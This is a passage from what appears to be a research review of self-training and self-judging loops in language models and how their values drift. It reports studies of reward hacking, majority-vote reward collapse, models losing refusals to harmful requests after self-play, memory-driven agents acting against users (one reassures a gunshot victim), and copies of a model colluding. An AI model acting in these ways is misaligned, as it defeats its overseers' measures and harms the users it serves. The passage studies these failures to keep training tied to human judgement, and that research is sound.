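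Fresh labels help with this second kind of error. If developers cover the same distance in k stages and train a new proxy on new labels at each stage, the formula for reinforcement learning gains a term, β · d · log k. In the example above, four stages would add about 2 points at the old peak. This assumes that α and β stay the same across stages, which nobody had tested. A self-judging loop also gets a new judge at every stage, but that judge is trained on the model's own judgments instead of new labels, so the extra term can't be assumed to apply.

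Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the gold score and found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO-style training.

More data raises the peak surprisingly slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

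√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the ceiling by only about 41%. Once K is well above log M, more optimisation gains nothing and may do harm. A loop that keeps optimising against one old set of human comparisons would therefore reach its limit early. The proof assumes that the starting model's choices are unrelated to the reward, though, and a pretrained model has already learned a good deal about what people like.

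### One model as author and examiner

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) studied a loop in which one model wrote essays and graded them. *Reward hacking* means raising a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. The model's weights never changed, so any drift had to arise within the conversation.

The researchers started with 23 college application essays by real applicants. One copy of GPT-3.5 marked an essay out of 10 using a written rubric and suggested changes, and another copy rewrote it. Each essay went through five rounds of this. The researchers hired 23 readers who had studied or taught the humanities to mark the essays with the same rubric. Three readers marked each version, and no reader saw two versions from the same chain of rewrites.

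The model and the readers gave the original essays similar marks. After rewriting, the model's marks were much higher than the readers', and in the last round the readers' marks fell while the model's stayed high. Grammar and punctuation were the only part of the rubric where the readers also saw steady improvement.

A published example shows how this can happen. A student describes leading a choral speaking team whose members don't turn up to practise. The model's marks under five headings averaged 5.8 for the original. The first rewrite changed the wording but kept the events, and the average rose to 7.6 and the mark for detail from 5 to 8. The original ended on a joke about the team reaching the top three. The second rewrite added two sentences after the joke on what the student had learned about leadership, and the mark for depth rose from 7 to 9. The third rewrite was identical to the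 second, but its mark for detail dropped from 9 to 7.

A copy of GPT-3.5 that saw one essay at a time, without the conversation, gave marks close to the readers'. Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds the author and the judge could see. The gap was clear when both saw the same number of rounds, and larger with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both copies to misread the rubric in the same way.

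GPT-4 also marked its own rewrites generously, but the readers' marks rose too in the later rounds. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better still. Other work suggests that the pattern also appears outside essays. In their survey of self-improvement, Chen and colleagues describe a study of literary translation with nine models. Repeated revision mostly improved fluency, style and terminology, and moved the text towards the reviser's own way of writing. It improved faithfulness to the original less reliably. Similarly, a model that keeps revising its advice to the dying friend's family could make the advice read better without making it wiser.

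### When agreement is the reward

Training on votes can produce a much larger gap. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the majority-vote reward described earlier, using 32 answers from the model to each mathematics problem. They used an answer key to measure the model's accuracy on separate test problems.

The method at first improved accuracy, which peaked at about twice the original model's. On two of three training sets, this peak matched the best result from training with the answer key. Later results depended on the problems.

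| Training problems | Result of voting with the current model |
| --- | --- |
| MATH, 12,000 problems | Collapse when training went beyond two passes through the data |
| DAPO, 17,398 harder problems | A peak after 400 to 600 steps, then collapse |
| The easiest third of DAPO | Still no collapse after three passes |
| AIME 2024, 30 problems | Accuracy levelled off and stayed there |

After the collapse on DAPO, the model responded to almost every problem with nearly random text followed by the same final answer. This earns the maximum reward because 32 identical answers agree perfectly. The earlier derivation predicted only that a model would become certain of whichever answer it initially favoured for each question. That derivation treats every question separately, but a real network uses the same weights for all of them, so it can learn one response that earns the reward on every question.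 A model rewarded for agreeing with itself about dying patients could end up telling every family the same thing, even when the patient had asked not to know.

When accuracy collapsed, the average reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. The training loop records both measures, so a developer without an answer key could treat such a jump as a warning. Slower drift would give no such signal, because reward also rises gradually when training succeeds.

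Shafayat and colleagues also tested whether the changing judge caused the problem. They had the original model vote on every problem once, stored the winning answers, and trained on those. Training was much more stable and reached about the same accuracy. Updating the votes added little in this case, and it let the model raise its reward by making its answers uniform. Fixed votes still contain the original model's mistakes, but training can't make them worse.

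Later experiments with smaller models were less encouraging. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that only a model specialised in mathematics, trained on MATH problems with majority votes as the reward, stayed stable over long training. The same model collapsed after about 200 steps when it was rewarded for its own confidence instead. A general model of the same size failed on science questions with either reward.

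Confidence rewards and majority-vote rewards also do different kinds of damage. *Co-rewarding* (2025) tested models on programming and general knowledge before and after they had collapsed in mathematics. Confidence rewards made these other abilities worse too, because the model concentrated its probability on a small set of tokens. Majority-vote rewards left them about the same. The model had mostly learned to put a consistent wrong answer in the box for the final result, and its reasoning still looked orderly. Shafayat and colleagues saw a more severe collapse, into random text, so the form of a collapse seems to depend on the set-up.

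The stable runs had easier problems, fewer problems, a model that was already good at the subject, or votes that didn't change. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026) still describes the conditions for success as unsettled, and adds that some reported gains may come from contamination, where models had already been trained on the test material. The judge score described in the first section had a gap that stayed flat for 100 steps, but that isn't good evidence about longer runs, because Shafayat and colleagues' model was also still improving at that stage.

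The advice about easy problems is hard to apply to questions of value. Shafayat and colleagues picked out easy problems without an answer key by how strongly the votes agreed, and this worked about as well as using the key. Strong agreement usually means that the model is right in mathematics, but on a moral question it may only mean that the model has a strong leaning. Training on the questions with the most agreement would then start with those where the model's bias is strongest.

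### Longer answers and higher marks

Open-ended writing has no final answer to count, so training loops that use it usually rely on grades. The most visible change is that responses get longer. Their length more than doubled in the self-rewarding model described earlier.

That model's win rate also rose. Yuan and colleagues split the test prompts into categories and found gains in most of them, but none in mathematics or logical reasoning. They concluded that their method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has, which fits the information limit on closed loops. The gains could also have come from fuller answers, which can impress a judge in most subjects but cannot correct a wrong calculation.

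Developers can avoid growth in length if they look for it. The length correction in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* kept the average answer between 1,949 and 2,064 characters over four rounds, and the win rate still rose in every round. So longer answers don't fully explain the gains from self-judging. But in the study of DPO-style training, a length correction did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

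The judge's scores also drifted upwards. The meta-judge, which compared the model's judgements with each other, tended to choose those that gave higher scores, so training on its choices pushed the judge towards the top of the scale. Part of a rising score therefore comes from the judge rather than the answers. The judge also becomes less useful, because if every answer gets 5 out of 5, the scores can't be used to choose which one to reinforce. Yuan and colleagues had noticed the beginnings of this problem before any self-training, when so many of their grading examples gave a score of 4 that they discarded some.

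The evidence is mixed on how many rounds a grading loop can run before its results get worse. The third-round decline in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, mentioned earlier, affected both the paper's own method and a model that graded its own answers. The meta-judge loop was still improving in its fourth round. The comparison version without a meta-judge was also improving, but only from 34.9% to 35.5%. The runs that declined used the same prompts in every round, while the others drew 5,000 prompts from a pool of 20,000 each time. The paper suggests that new prompts might help. The experiments also used different models and controlled length differently, and four rounds is not many, so they don't settle how long a loop can keep improving.

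### Do judges prefer their own writing?

A judge may also favour its own outputs over texts by people or other models, which *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) calls *self-preference*. The paper distinguishes this from *self-recognition*, the ability to pick out one's own text. Neither term implies that a model has a concept of itself. A judge could prefer its own style because it matches what the judge learned to write, even if the judge cannot identify that style as its own.

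A model that rates its own work highly may be biased, or the work may be good. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separated the two possibilities using questions with objectively correct answers. It counted a judge's preference for its own answer as legitimate if that answer was better and harmful if it was worse. Much of the self-preference in capable models was legitimate. Stronger models were wrong less often, but when they were wrong, they favoured their own answers more strongly than weaker models did. Judges showed less harmful self-preference when they reasoned at length before deciding.

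On questions of value, human verdicts have to take the place of the correct answers. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of model judges, compares each judge with people and with six other models, called control judges:

self-preference = (judge − people) − (control judges − people)

Each term is the share of comparisons in which the judge, the control judges or people chose the answer written by the judge's own model. Suppose the judge chose it 60% of the time, the control judges 56% and people 50%. The judge's share is 10 points higher than people's, but the control judges' share is also 6 points higher, which leaves 4 points of self-preference. *PRIMEAPE* found a positive value for most of the pairs it tested.

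If everyone rates the same pairs, the human figure cancels out of this formula, and self-preference is the difference between the judge's figure and the control judges' figure. This is a sensible way to isolate favouritism, but the other 6 points matter more for value learning because they reflect a preference that the models share with one another and not with people. Replacing the judge with a different company's model would remove the 4 points of self-preference but not the 6 points of shared preference.

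In most self-judging loops, one model writes all the candidate answers, so self-preference doesn't favor any of them. It becomes a problem when some of the candidates are written by people. A judge choosing between a nurse's blunt advice to the dying friend's family and its own more polished advice might rate the polished advice higher, and training would then discourage the only answer that came from experience.

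### What no reward measures

Even a perfectly accurate reward covers only some properties of an answer, and the others can change without affecting it. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied this with the language in which models reason. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often train them by checking only the final answer against a key. Over the course of such training, the reasoning can become ungrammatical or turn ordinary words to unusual uses. Sullivan and Koller call this *language drift*. They define its size as the average, over prompts, of

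KL(human language ‖ model)

Training on final answers alone provably sets no upper limit on how far a model's language can drift from human language. Imitating written examples does set a limit, because the examples stay at a fixed distance from human language. These results concern what training permits and don't imply that a typical run will drift far.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and they conclude that readable reasoning may come at the expense of performance. This is less alarming than it sounds because they measure drift by KL divergence. The highest reward requires complete certainty in the most likely answer, which makes the KL divergence infinite even if the model writes flawless English. The theorem also doesn't show how much a given limit would lower the reward, and they acknowledge that the reduction could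 be very small.

The experiments give better evidence that drift occurs in practice. Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on school mathematics problems, either by rewarding correct final answers or by having them imitate written solutions. They repeated each kind of training five times. To measure how readable the reasoning was, they cut it off at ten points and asked three other models to guess the final answer from the reasoning up to that point, without the question. In the table, a negative number means the reasoning was harder to follow after training on rewards than after imitation.

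| Model | Accuracy after rewards | Accuracy after imitation | Difference in readability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 79% | 63% | 0.02 |

Weaker performance doesn't explain the difference, since comparing versions of similar accuracy gave almost the same numbers. Sullivan and Koller propose that drift happens when a model has to discover new behaviour. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, but it often spoiled its result by going on to invent further questions. About two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn how to solve the problems, and the reward didn't depend on how they expressed the solution. With only three models, this remains a hypothesis. The readers were also small language models, not people.

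Each run also drifted in its own direction. Among copies of Llama that differed only in their random seeds, those trained on rewards were worse at following one another's reasoning than those trained by imitation, and the same was true of Gemma. This matters because debate and self-judging often assume that a copy of a model can competently read the model's arguments. A change that depends on the random seed also fails the previous section's test for whether a change is a response to reasons.

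The rewards in this experiment came from an answer key and stayed accurate, so they did not drift. Similar changes could still happen to values. A rubric for advice to families might score accuracy, clarity and kindness, but not how strongly the advice urges people to defer to doctors. Training could then shift that attitude in either direction while every score remained correct, and developers would find out only if they questioned the model about deference before and after training.

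## Evidence that a model's expressed values change under training

Developers can check whether training has changed a model's values by asking it the same questions before and after training and comparing the answers. What they learn depends on which questions they choose and how much the answers vary for reasons other than training.

### What the measurements can miss

Researchers mostly use four kinds of measure.

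| Measure | What researchers count | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stance on contested questions | Answers that support, oppose or stay neutral | Stances that depend on how someone puts the question |
| Choices in dilemmas | Which option the model picks, or whom it blames | The reasons for the choice |
| Refusal rates | Harmful requests that the model declines | Values on anything that isn't a harmful request |
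| Behaviour in agent tasks | Tasks in which the model does something unsafe | Whether it became less cautious or just more capable |

A model's stated positions can change without any training. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) reports that models took consistent positions on political claims when asked the same question repeatedly, but changed some of them when the prompt also contained arguments for or against the claim. *PoliticsBench* (2026) found more stability in four-stage role-played conversations, where none of its eight models moved by more than 8.5 points between the first and last stages on a 200-point scale from conservative to liberal.

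A test can also miss a change in a model's *disposition*, its stable tendency to behave in a certain way. Kaplan (2026) showed this in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* with two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which does not. He fine-tuned both on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. He then asked them about unrelated matters, such as whether they would accept more access than their task required.

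Llama's answers got worse as the share of harmful advice in its training data rose. Qwen's answers looked the same as those of a model trained only on correct advice until the share reached 90%, although readings of its internal activations had been shifting all along. When Kaplan switched off Qwen's reasoning, the same weights produced answers that worsened steadily with the harmful share. The reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers, so it wasn't hiding bad intentions. But a developer who tested Qwen only in its usual setting, with reasoning on, would have concluded that its disposition was unchanged.

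Kaplan also ran a *null test*, which compares two sets of answers from the same unchanged model. Any difference between them is noise, so the test shows how large a real change must be to be detectable. A single score across all his questions would have missed the change, because it was concentrated in a few dispositions.

He argues that an AI judge's biases cancel out in a before-and-after comparison as long as they stay the same. The judge from a self-judging loop is therefore unsuitable, because it changes along with the model.

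### How much ordinary training changes values

Ordinary training on outside data also changes a model's values, so the effects of self-training need to be compared with those changes. Bhatia and colleagues, whose drift measure the first section described, tracked four pretrained models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They took 550 questions on 11 topics from a collection of prompts written by people in 75 countries. Each model answered every question five times at regular points in training.

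Besides the drift magnitude, Bhatia and colleagues measured how quickly a stance changed:

drift time = steps until the stance is close to its highest or lowest value / total steps

"Close" means within the 95% confidence interval of that extreme value. With a drift time of 0.09, the change is essentially complete after 9% of training.

The first stage was *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. On immigration, training Llama 3 3B on WildChat, which contains real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Training it on Alpaca, whose examples were written by a model, raised that probability by only 0.01 and the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The models picked up the stances in the data. Across the topics, 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and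 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to shape what they say about immigration. A language model wrote the answers in both, so ordinary fine-tuning can pass one model's stances on to another.

The next stage was preference training with three algorithms: PPO, DPO and SimPO. PPO is the reinforcement learning method usually used in RLHF. SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and only requires the preferred answer to be more probable than the rejected one by a set margin. The table shows how much the probability of a supportive answer changed when the comparisons came from UltraFeedback, a popular public dataset.

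| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abortion | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Immigration | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Climate change | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training changes values very little. This conclusion fits the abortion results better than the climate results, where SimPO's shift of 0.27 is larger than the shift Alpaca caused on immigration. The DPO column also doesn't show that, on all three topics, DPO made neutral answers less likely by 0.10 to 0.13 and opposing answers more likely by 0.06 to 0.10.

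They attribute the small shifts to a narrow *value gap*. The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets mostly express the same stance and differ in length, tone or style, so the comparisons contain little information about values. To test this, they had a model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. In one version of the dataset the supportive answer was always preferred, and in the other it was always rejected.

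On immigration, the three algorithms gave different results from the same data. PPO left Llama 3 3B's support unchanged when the data favoured support and lowered it by only 0.02 when the data favoured opposition. DPO raised support by 0.53 when the data favoured it. When the data favoured opposition, which the model rarely expressed, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards it. SimPO, which stops widening the gap between preferred and rejected responses once it reaches a set margin, raised support by 0.15. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to its KL penalty, and weakening the penalty allowed larger shifts.

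So the choice of algorithm affects the values a model expresses, but the effect depends on the data. SimPO changed support for climate action much more than DPO did on the public dataset, while DPO changed support for immigration much more than SimPO did on the artificial one.

In a self-judging loop, one model writes both answers in a pair and then judges them. If one answer advises telling the dying friend and the other advises silence, the value gap is wide, and the model will probably pick the stance it already favours. In the experiment, DPO shifted values most when the value gap was wide and the chosen answer matched the model's existing stance.

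### Refusals after self-training

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied how systems that improve through their own experience can go wrong in unintended ways, which they call *misevolution*. One of their test cases was Absolute Zero, a self-play method in which a model invents coding problems and then solves them. A program runs the code to check each solution, so the reward is based on ground truth, but it covers only coding.

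The researchers gave the models harmful requests before and after self-training. HarmBench contains 400 such requests, and RedCode-Gen contains 160 instructions to write malicious software.

| Starting model | Safe answers on HarmBench | Refusals on RedCode-Gen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | – |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | – |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 70.5% → 63.5% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
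| Qwen2.5 Coder 14B | 66.5% → 60.8% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

The smallest drop on HarmBench, 4.5 percentage points, amounts to only 18 answers, so some of it may be chance. But the share of safe answers also fell by 5.7 to 9.4 points for all four models on a test with more than 21,000 prompts. When Shao and colleagues repeated the self-training and tested two models every ten steps, safety declined gradually over the 200 steps.

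Researchers looked through the problems and solutions the 7B Coder model generated and found nothing harmful. They then trained the original model to imitate the correct solutions, without self-play or rewards. Its share of safe answers on HarmBench fell further, to 52.25%. They suspect the pressure to get better at the task overwrites safety training. Other researchers have found that safety can erode when a model trains on harmless data from outside, so the cause may be narrow training in general. Comparing these models with a copy trained for just as long on coding problems written by people would isolate the effect of self-training.

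Adding human guidance afterwards, by training on 1,000 examples of safe behaviour, raised the 7B base model's safety score on HarmBench from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original 64.0%.

Shao and colleagues also tested SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising on tasks of increasing difficulty. After self-training, it completed an unsafe action in 55.3% of risky test tasks, up from 39.5%. Some of that increase may reflect greater competence, because its success rate on ordinary word-processing tasks rose from 4.4% to 31.8%, and an agent that finishes more tasks will finish more unsafe ones. But SEAgent also lost its earlier habit of refusing, which is better evidence of a changed disposition than the completion rate. Before self-training, it declined to insert a horrific picture into a video to frighten viewers, but afterwards it began the task.

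### Drift in memory and conversation

An agent's behaviour can change without any change to its weights if it stores notes on past tasks and reads them before starting new ones. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B collect notes on strategies from ordinary software repairs over three rounds. Its refusal rate on RedCode-Gen fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. When they told it to treat the notes as reference material and decide for itself, the rate rose to 66.9%.

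They also wrote 40 cases in which an agent's records linked a questionable action to satisfied customers. In one, a medical agent's records showed that patients liked being reassured. When a patient reported a gunshot wound, the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. In a single run of all 40 cases, GPT-5 acted against the user's or the company's interests in 14 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39. Without the records, none of the models they tested did so in any case. Similarly, an agent that advises families like the dying friend's could learn from its records that relatives rate advice to stay silent more highly.

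This kind of change can be sudden. A customer-service agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had become much less safe, because it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings.

In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) reported similar changes, again with the weights fixed, in agents whose prompts included a history of their earlier actions and rewards. In one test, they first trained a small Qwen model to use a coding tool for mathematics, then had it solve a series of easy problems that didn't need the tool. The version trained with DPO used the tool on 59.2% of hard problems when its history contained no easy problems, but on only 28.7% when it contained five. Its accuracy fell from 62.4% to 49.0%, slightly below the 50.3% that the model without this training reached with five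 easy problems in its history.

The agent earned less as a result of this change, although Han and colleagues describe it as a shift towards self-interest. Each correct answer to a hard problem was worth 5 units, and skipping the tool saved 0.5. Going by the averages, the agent lost about 0.67 units per hard problem through wrong answers and saved about 0.15 by skipping the tool. It seems to have picked up a habit from the easy problems, and there is no sign that its goals changed.

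In another test, eight copies of a model decided in each round whether to collude. Collusion was rewarded only if enough of them took part. When four colluders were enough, 76.8% of the untrained copies colluded at first, compared with 57.1% after DPO training against collusion and 35.7% after reinforcement learning. Over three rounds, collusion became more common when two or four colluders were enough. When six or eight were needed, early attempts failed and the rate often fell to almost zero. Experience therefore weakened the effect of the training only where collusion was rewarded. In the example Han and colleagues print, colluding means sharing information, which isn't obviously wrong.

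They conclude that alignment erodes rapidly in such agents, but the result of their bargaining test is evidence against this. Agents negotiated for six rounds, each assigned to push a number up or down. Those trained with DPO kept to their roles throughout, while untrained agents broke theirs more and more often.

Copies of a model can also drift together without a task or a reward. In the system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), which reports tests of the model, Anthropic calls one pattern in conversations between copies the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An *attractor* is a state that a process tends to reach from many starting points. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish, the interviewer says that two copies that talk for long enough converge on something like Buddhism or Eastern mysticism, and he reads out several lines, including one that begins "All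 gratitude in one spiral".

This is drift within a conversation. Each reply becomes part of the other copy's prompt, so a small shared tendency can build up, but the weights stay the same and the buildup doesn't carry over to a new conversation. Such drift is also weak evidence about values, because a model that ends up exchanging blessings with its copy might still give the same advice about the dying friend. Training a model on such transcripts could make the pattern permanent.

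### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Developers might try to prevent this by removing any text that shows the unwanted trait. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a trait can survive such filtering, an effect called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard experiment:

1. An instruction tells a model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
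2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A program discards any output that contains anything except numbers.
4. A copy of the same model, the student, trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction.
5. When researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, it answers "cat" more often than before.

The adjustments that help the student predict the teacher's numbers also shift other parts of its behaviour. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains this through steering vectors, which are directions that produce a trait when added to a model's internal activations. Preferences for animals that steering failed to produce, such as raccoons and frogs, also failed to transfer through numbers.

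Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It appeared when they trained a small add-on to the student's weights, a technique called LoRA, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the *system prompt*, a standing instruction at the start of a conversation. In one test, the student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and in 12.9% with no system prompt. The original model named them in 8.9%.

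Researchers disagree about whether teacher and student must share a base model. Cloud and colleagues concluded that they largely must when the data consists of numbers. *Beyond Owls* (2026) fits that view. A teacher that was good at counting letters wrote answers to unrelated instructions, and a student from the same base model became better at counting letters. A student from a different base model scored 9.5%, no better than before, although direct training raised its score to 80.9%.

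A preference can pass between models that don't share a base, though a shared base makes the transfer much stronger. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers after training on lists of numbers from a Qwen model with a preference for cats, compared with none in 1,000 before training. A Qwen student trained on the same lists named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs.

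A model that trains on its own text shares a base with the writer by definition. If it imitates a fair sample of its own outputs, though, it has nothing new to pick up. With ∇ for the change caused by a small adjustment to the weights, the average push at the start of training is

Σ π(y) · ∇ log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities of all possible texts always add up to one. *Beyond Owls* included a check of this kind. A student trained on answers from its own base model stayed at that model's level of 26.6%.

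The risk arises when the model that writes the training text differs from the student model trained on it. The writer may have had a special instruction or a long memory, or it may be a later version that has already drifted. Developers who notice drift might restart from the original weights but keep the text that the drifted version wrote. That would repeat the subliminal learning experiment, and removing every passage about dying patients might not remove a tendency to stay silent. The subliminal learning experiments used favourite animals and letter counting, so it is unknown how easily a moral leaning would transfer.

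### Following values over repeated rounds

Most of the evidence on self-training concerns safety behaviour. Shao and colleagues measured refusals and unsafe actions, and Han and colleagues measured tool use, collusion and obedience to assigned roles. Bhatia and colleagues measured stances on moral and political questions, but their models trained on outside data. Safety behaviour and moral views can change independently. For example, a model can become more willing to write malicious code without changing its view of honesty towards dying people.

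Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, come closer to tracking how values change over time. They cite earlier work in which GPT-2, a small model from 2019, became more politically biased over rounds of training. In their own experiments, they gave newer models one of seven traits, including misanthropy, flattery and a mystical tone they call "bliss", then trained each new model on text from the one before. Many of the prompts asked for advice on personal dilemmas. Another model scored each answer from 1 to 100 for how strongly it showed the trait.

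When each round restarted from the original weights, the trait usually held steady or faded. With enough data, bliss lasted for 20 rounds without getting stronger. With free-form documents instead of advice, the trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs. Growth was also easy to disrupt. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model learned from 24 examples, but with two more examples it faded almost completely by the sixth round. When traits did grow in these runs, the text usually became less coherent, and one model eventually produced almost nothing but emojis.

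These results are reassuring, but Roe and colleagues counted a trait as growing only if its score rose at least 15 points above the first trained model's from the fourth round onwards. This threshold filters out noise, but it would also exclude a steady rise of 14 points, which could matter a great deal on a moral question.

Traits grew much more reliably when the weights carried over from round to round and training used DPO. In every round, the preferred answer came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original. Some models reached an extreme form of the trait, often while staying fairly coherent. When each round started from the original weights, growth mostly disappeared.

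This set-up pushes the model away from its starting point in every round. It simulates users who always prefer the newest version, though real users may not. SPIN works in the opposite direction, because its training labels the example answers as better than the model's own text. In the self-rewarding loop, both answers come from the current model, so the direction of any drift depends on the judge.

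*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) compares repeated training on human-written text with repeated training on model-generated text, a comparison the misevolution experiments lacked. It measured bias as the gap between men and women in how accurately models predicted their occupations from short biographies. With human-written text, the gap stayed between roughly 11 and 13 over several rounds of training. With model-generated text, it generally grew, and it grew before general knowledge had declined much, so a developer watching only for a loss of ability would have noticed the problem late.

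Gender bias in guessing occupations is a narrow part of what people mean by values, but the same design would work for moral judgements. Researchers could put Bhatia and colleagues' 550 questions to a self-judging model after every round, and to a copy trained for just as long on human-written text.

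## What keeps a self-training loop tied to human judgement

Testing a model after every round can reveal that its values have drifted, but stopping the drift requires an outside reference that influences the training itself. The available references differ in how strongly they constrain training, how much they cost and whose judgement they reflect.

### How strong the tie has to be

The question about the dying friend gives a small illustration. The model starts with a probability of 50% for telling him and 30% for asking how much he wants to know. An earlier section showed that a loop which rewards the model's own log-probabilities makes telling almost certain. To follow the contest between the two answers, let

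L = log(probability of asking / probability of telling)

which starts at log(0.30 / 0.50) = −0.51. A negative L means that telling leads. In that loop, with λ = 1, L doubles every round.

Now suppose the KL penalty measures the distance from the starting model instead of from the latest one. The update becomes

L(next) = L(0) + L / λ

If λ is greater than 1, L settles at L(0) · λ / (λ − 1). With λ = 2 this is −1.02, so asking ends up 36% as probable as telling, down from 60%. With λ = 1.1 it is −5.6, and asking has almost disappeared. With λ at 1 or below, L never settles. A fixed reference can therefore keep L bounded, but it can't change the sign of L, so if the starting model favours the wrong answer, the final model will too.

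To reverse the outcome, something outside the model has to favour asking. Suppose human verdicts add a bonus h to the reward for asking in every round, while the reference moves with the model again and λ = 1. Then

L(next) = 2L + h

| Round | L with h = 0.4 | L with h = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | −0.51 | −0.51 |
| 1 | −0.62 | −0.42 |
| 2 | −0.84 | −0.24 |
| 3 | −1.29 | 0.11 |
| 4 | −2.17 | 0.83 |

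The larger bonus makes asking win and the smaller one fails, because the bonus has to exceed telling's initial lead of 0.51. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward difference is about 0.4 if 60% of a panel prefers asking, and about 0.6 if 65% does. Raising that share by five percentage points can therefore change the outcome from near-certain telling to near-certain asking.

Each round without human input doubles the bonus that developers will need later. After three such rounds, they need a bonus of 4.1, which would require more than 98% of the panel to favour asking. If the developers withdraw the bonus of 0.6 too early, after only two rounds, L is still negative and telling wins.

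A fixed reference and a bonus work better together. With λ = 2, L settles at 2L(0) + h, which is −0.62 for the smaller bonus and −0.42 for the larger. Asking then gets 35% or 40% of the two answers' combined probability, so a small difference between panels makes a small difference to the model. But a clear majority also moves the model less, and asking becomes the more likely answer only if about 74% of the panel prefer it.

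These thresholds don't predict what happens in real training, which changes one set of weights for all questions at once. But they help explain why a little human input can have no lasting effect on a loop that amplifies its own leanings.

### Fresh verdicts and outside judges

The most direct source of such a bonus, and the most expensive, is people who judge the latest model's answers in every round. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that training used about 300,000 preference pairs for the open model Tülu 3 and more than 1.4 million human comparisons for Meta's Llama 2-Chat. At one minute each, 1.4 million comparisons would take one person about 23,000 hours, or nearly twelve years of full-time work.

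People can judge outputs with less effort by accepting or rejecting them before the next model trains on them. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied loops with this kind of filter in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. The filter, which they call a verifier, can be a person or a better model. They trained a small image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own pictures. The pictures degraded badly without a verifier, but with one they became sharp enough to look comparable to those of a generator trained on 60,000 real images.

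Their theory is less encouraging about the long run. In its simplest form, the model estimates a single number and the verifier has an estimate of its own, c. The verifier accepts an output y if

|y − c| ≤ tolerance

Over many rounds, the model's estimate converges to c, the verifier's estimate. A stricter tolerance changes the speed of convergence but not the limit. Suppose the truth is 10, the verifier's estimate is 12 and the model starts at 5. The model improves until it reaches 10, then gets worse as it continues towards 12, so a developer who checked only the early rounds would see only the improvement.

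A judge that developers train separately and then freeze has the same property. It takes few resources to consult and can't drift along with the policy, which is why stored majority votes made training more stable in the experiment described earlier. But its mistakes are also frozen, so if its verdicts usually favor families staying silent, the policy will end up favoring that too. Developers should therefore check how a judge rules on contested questions before training starts.

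People can also write the standard down and revise it, as developers could with the principles in Constitutional AI. Revising it takes very little work compared with making a million comparisons. If families complain that a model never suggests asking the patient, someone can add a sentence about asking, and anyone can read the new version and object to it. But the model's interpretation can depend heavily on wording, as the self-rewarding experiment showed, so people still need to check the verdicts a revised principle produces before relying on it. They may need to check only hundreds of verdicts, rather than hundreds of thousands.

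### Keeping human text in the mix

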